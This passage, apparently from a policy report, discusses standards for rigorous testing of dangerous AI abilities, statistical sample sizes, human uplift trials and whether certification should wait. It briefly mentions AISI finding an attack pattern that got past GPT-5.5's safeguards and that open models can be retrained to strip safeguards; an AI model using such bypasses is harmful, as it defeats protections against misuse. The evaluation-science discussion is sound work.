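The format of the questions may also affect test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risk from chemical, biological and similar knowledge. This prediction is based on tests of other properties and still needs to be checked. It is plausible because a person trying to make a weapon needs instructions and has no list of answers to choose from.

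### Proposed standards for a rigorous test

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed four qualities that tests of general-purpose models should have. Three of its four authors worked at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

| Quality | What it means | Examples of how to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true in the test setting | Large enough samples; random order of questions; evidence that the model did not see the questions in training |
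| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Experts on the risk help design the test; testers try hard to draw out the ability and record how the test differs from reality |
| Reproducibility | Others get a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions | Secure release of data and code; full records of the set-up |
| Portability | Other institutions can run the test on their own equipment | Shared software that works with many different models |

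Meta's safety tests of its Llama 3 model illustrate a lack of external validity. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply retrain it to remove the safeguards. Even a perfectly accurate test could therefore be a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the model.

The Code of Practice requires the first three qualities but not portability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires testers to match the skill and effort of the people likely to misuse the model. That is the right benchmark for effort, but it is hard to apply to a state intelligence service, whose budget and methods are secret.

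RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) groups practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other fields into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, covers automated tests in more detail. The table sorts the network's advice into RAND's stages.

| Stage | What the network advises |
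|---|---|
| Design | Define exactly which ability the test measures; calculate how many tasks it needs; write down and approve the plan before receiving the model |
| Implementation | Adjust instructions and tools on one set of tasks and report results from another; give every version of the test a number |
| Execution | Start with small runs to catch faults; repeat each task; cut off the internet unless the task needs it; compare automatic grades with human ones |
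| Documentation | Keep full logs; record the model version, settings and safeguards; report the uncertainty and the settings that testers tried and dropped |

Keeping the final tasks separate prevents testers from tuning their tools until the score looks right, but it shrinks the sample. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests reserving 20–30% of the tasks for the final result. In the study of computing power, AISI's set had 71 hacking tasks, so 14 to 21 would be reserved. If a model solved none of 20, the 95% upper bound on its success rate at similar tasks would still be about 14%. Testers therefore need many more tasks to get a precise answer from a fair procedure, and new hacking tasks are expensive to write.

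The guidance also leaves out some of the most important tests, including attacks on safeguards and studies with human participants. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

Paskov and Berglund's group warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field. They proposed a task force of independent researchers, attached to the EU's scientific panel or its advisory forum, to keep the standards up to date. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication from ISED, recommends that reports state a test's purpose and the kind of user considered. A rule requiring this should last longer than a fixed token limit, which would be out of date within months.

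### What must the assessors know?

Measuring the stadium system's error rate requires more knowledge of statistics than of machine learning. The assessors must recruit the right mix of people, record each person's identity, and notice when 30,000 images contain only 300 faces. They also need to know football grounds well enough to anticipate rain, scarves and floodlights. They can count false alarms without understanding how the network recognises a face, but they need that knowledge to explain the errors.

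Testing a model for a dangerous ability takes patience as well as engineering skill and knowledge of the danger. METR halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 because people read the logs of what the model had done. Software can search the logs for suspicious runs, but a person still has to check a sample of its findings.

A human uplift study measures whether a model helps people do something harmful. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or only a web search, then compare how well the two groups do. These studies require large samples and experience with controlled trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, a study needs about 200 people in each group. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found difficulties at every stage. Some of these researchers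 now share standard tasks, which makes trials easier to compare.

The Code of Practice suggests three signs that a member of a testing team is qualified: research or engineering experience relevant to the risk, such as a PhD; a published test method of their own; or three years' work in the field. None of them is about statistics, so a team of excellent hackers could meet all three and still draw the wrong conclusion from 20 failed attempts.

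### Should certification wait for better tests?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risks, worries that testing for dangerous abilities "isn't mature enough" for the role people expect it to play. It wants tests that can confirm a serious risk as well as rule one out. The foundation helped pay for RAND's suggestions, so it has already put money into the remedy it recommends, but others have reached similar conclusions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* criticises developers and researchers who make sweeping claims about a model's abilities after testing it on narrow tasks.

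Tests also become too easy as models improve. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow hacking tests takes a person 12 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time, so the set can no longer show the limits of such models.

The case for testing now is that even an immature method can find real faults. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI could use that finding without a theory of how to measure safeguards in general. AISI adds that the science advances faster when more organisations attempt rigorous tests. Its own experience supports this, because it learned how much the token limit matters by running tests with different limits and now tests models at several limits.

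Both sides can draw on the history of medicine. Early drug regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Kaur notes that regulators responded by demanding larger, better planned trials rather than abandoning trials. But they also stopped companies from selling new drugs until the trials were complete. Those who want to delay the release of powerful models can fairly ask why these should go on sale before testing is complete.

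Whether to postpone certification depends on what that would delay. The EU issues no certificates for general-purpose models, so waiting would not delay their release. Companies would just release the same models with less evidence about them. A biometric system that needs a notified body's certificate, however, would stay off the market until it was certified.

There is no good reason to wait for better science before certifying the stadium system. The statistical methods are old and reliable, and a notified body could certify an error rate for specified groups and conditions as soon as someone decides what rate is acceptable. A general certificate of safety for a model would be premature, because no present test could support it. Test results can still justify restricting a model or strengthening its safeguards.

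An evaluator's wording of a result matters a great deal. Another laboratory can check the statement "The model solved none of 20 tasks, with 50 million tokens for each and its safeguards off", whereas "The model cannot attack a company network" claims more than any test has shown. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should also require evaluators to state and defend their assumptions. For example, developers' safety plans often rely on noticing a weaker form of a dangerous ability before the full ability appears. This works only if enough time and computing power separate the two. A developer could support that assumption with evidence from its earlier models.

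Developers also need a rule for inconclusive tests. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra cautiously when it could not rule out the top level of hacking ability, and the AI Office could expect the same of every developer. A developer that could not rule out an ability after a reasonable effort would protect the model as if the ability were present. This would sometimes put expensive safeguards on a harmless model. The developer could avoid that cost by paying for a better test, which would give companies a commercial reason to improve the science of testing.
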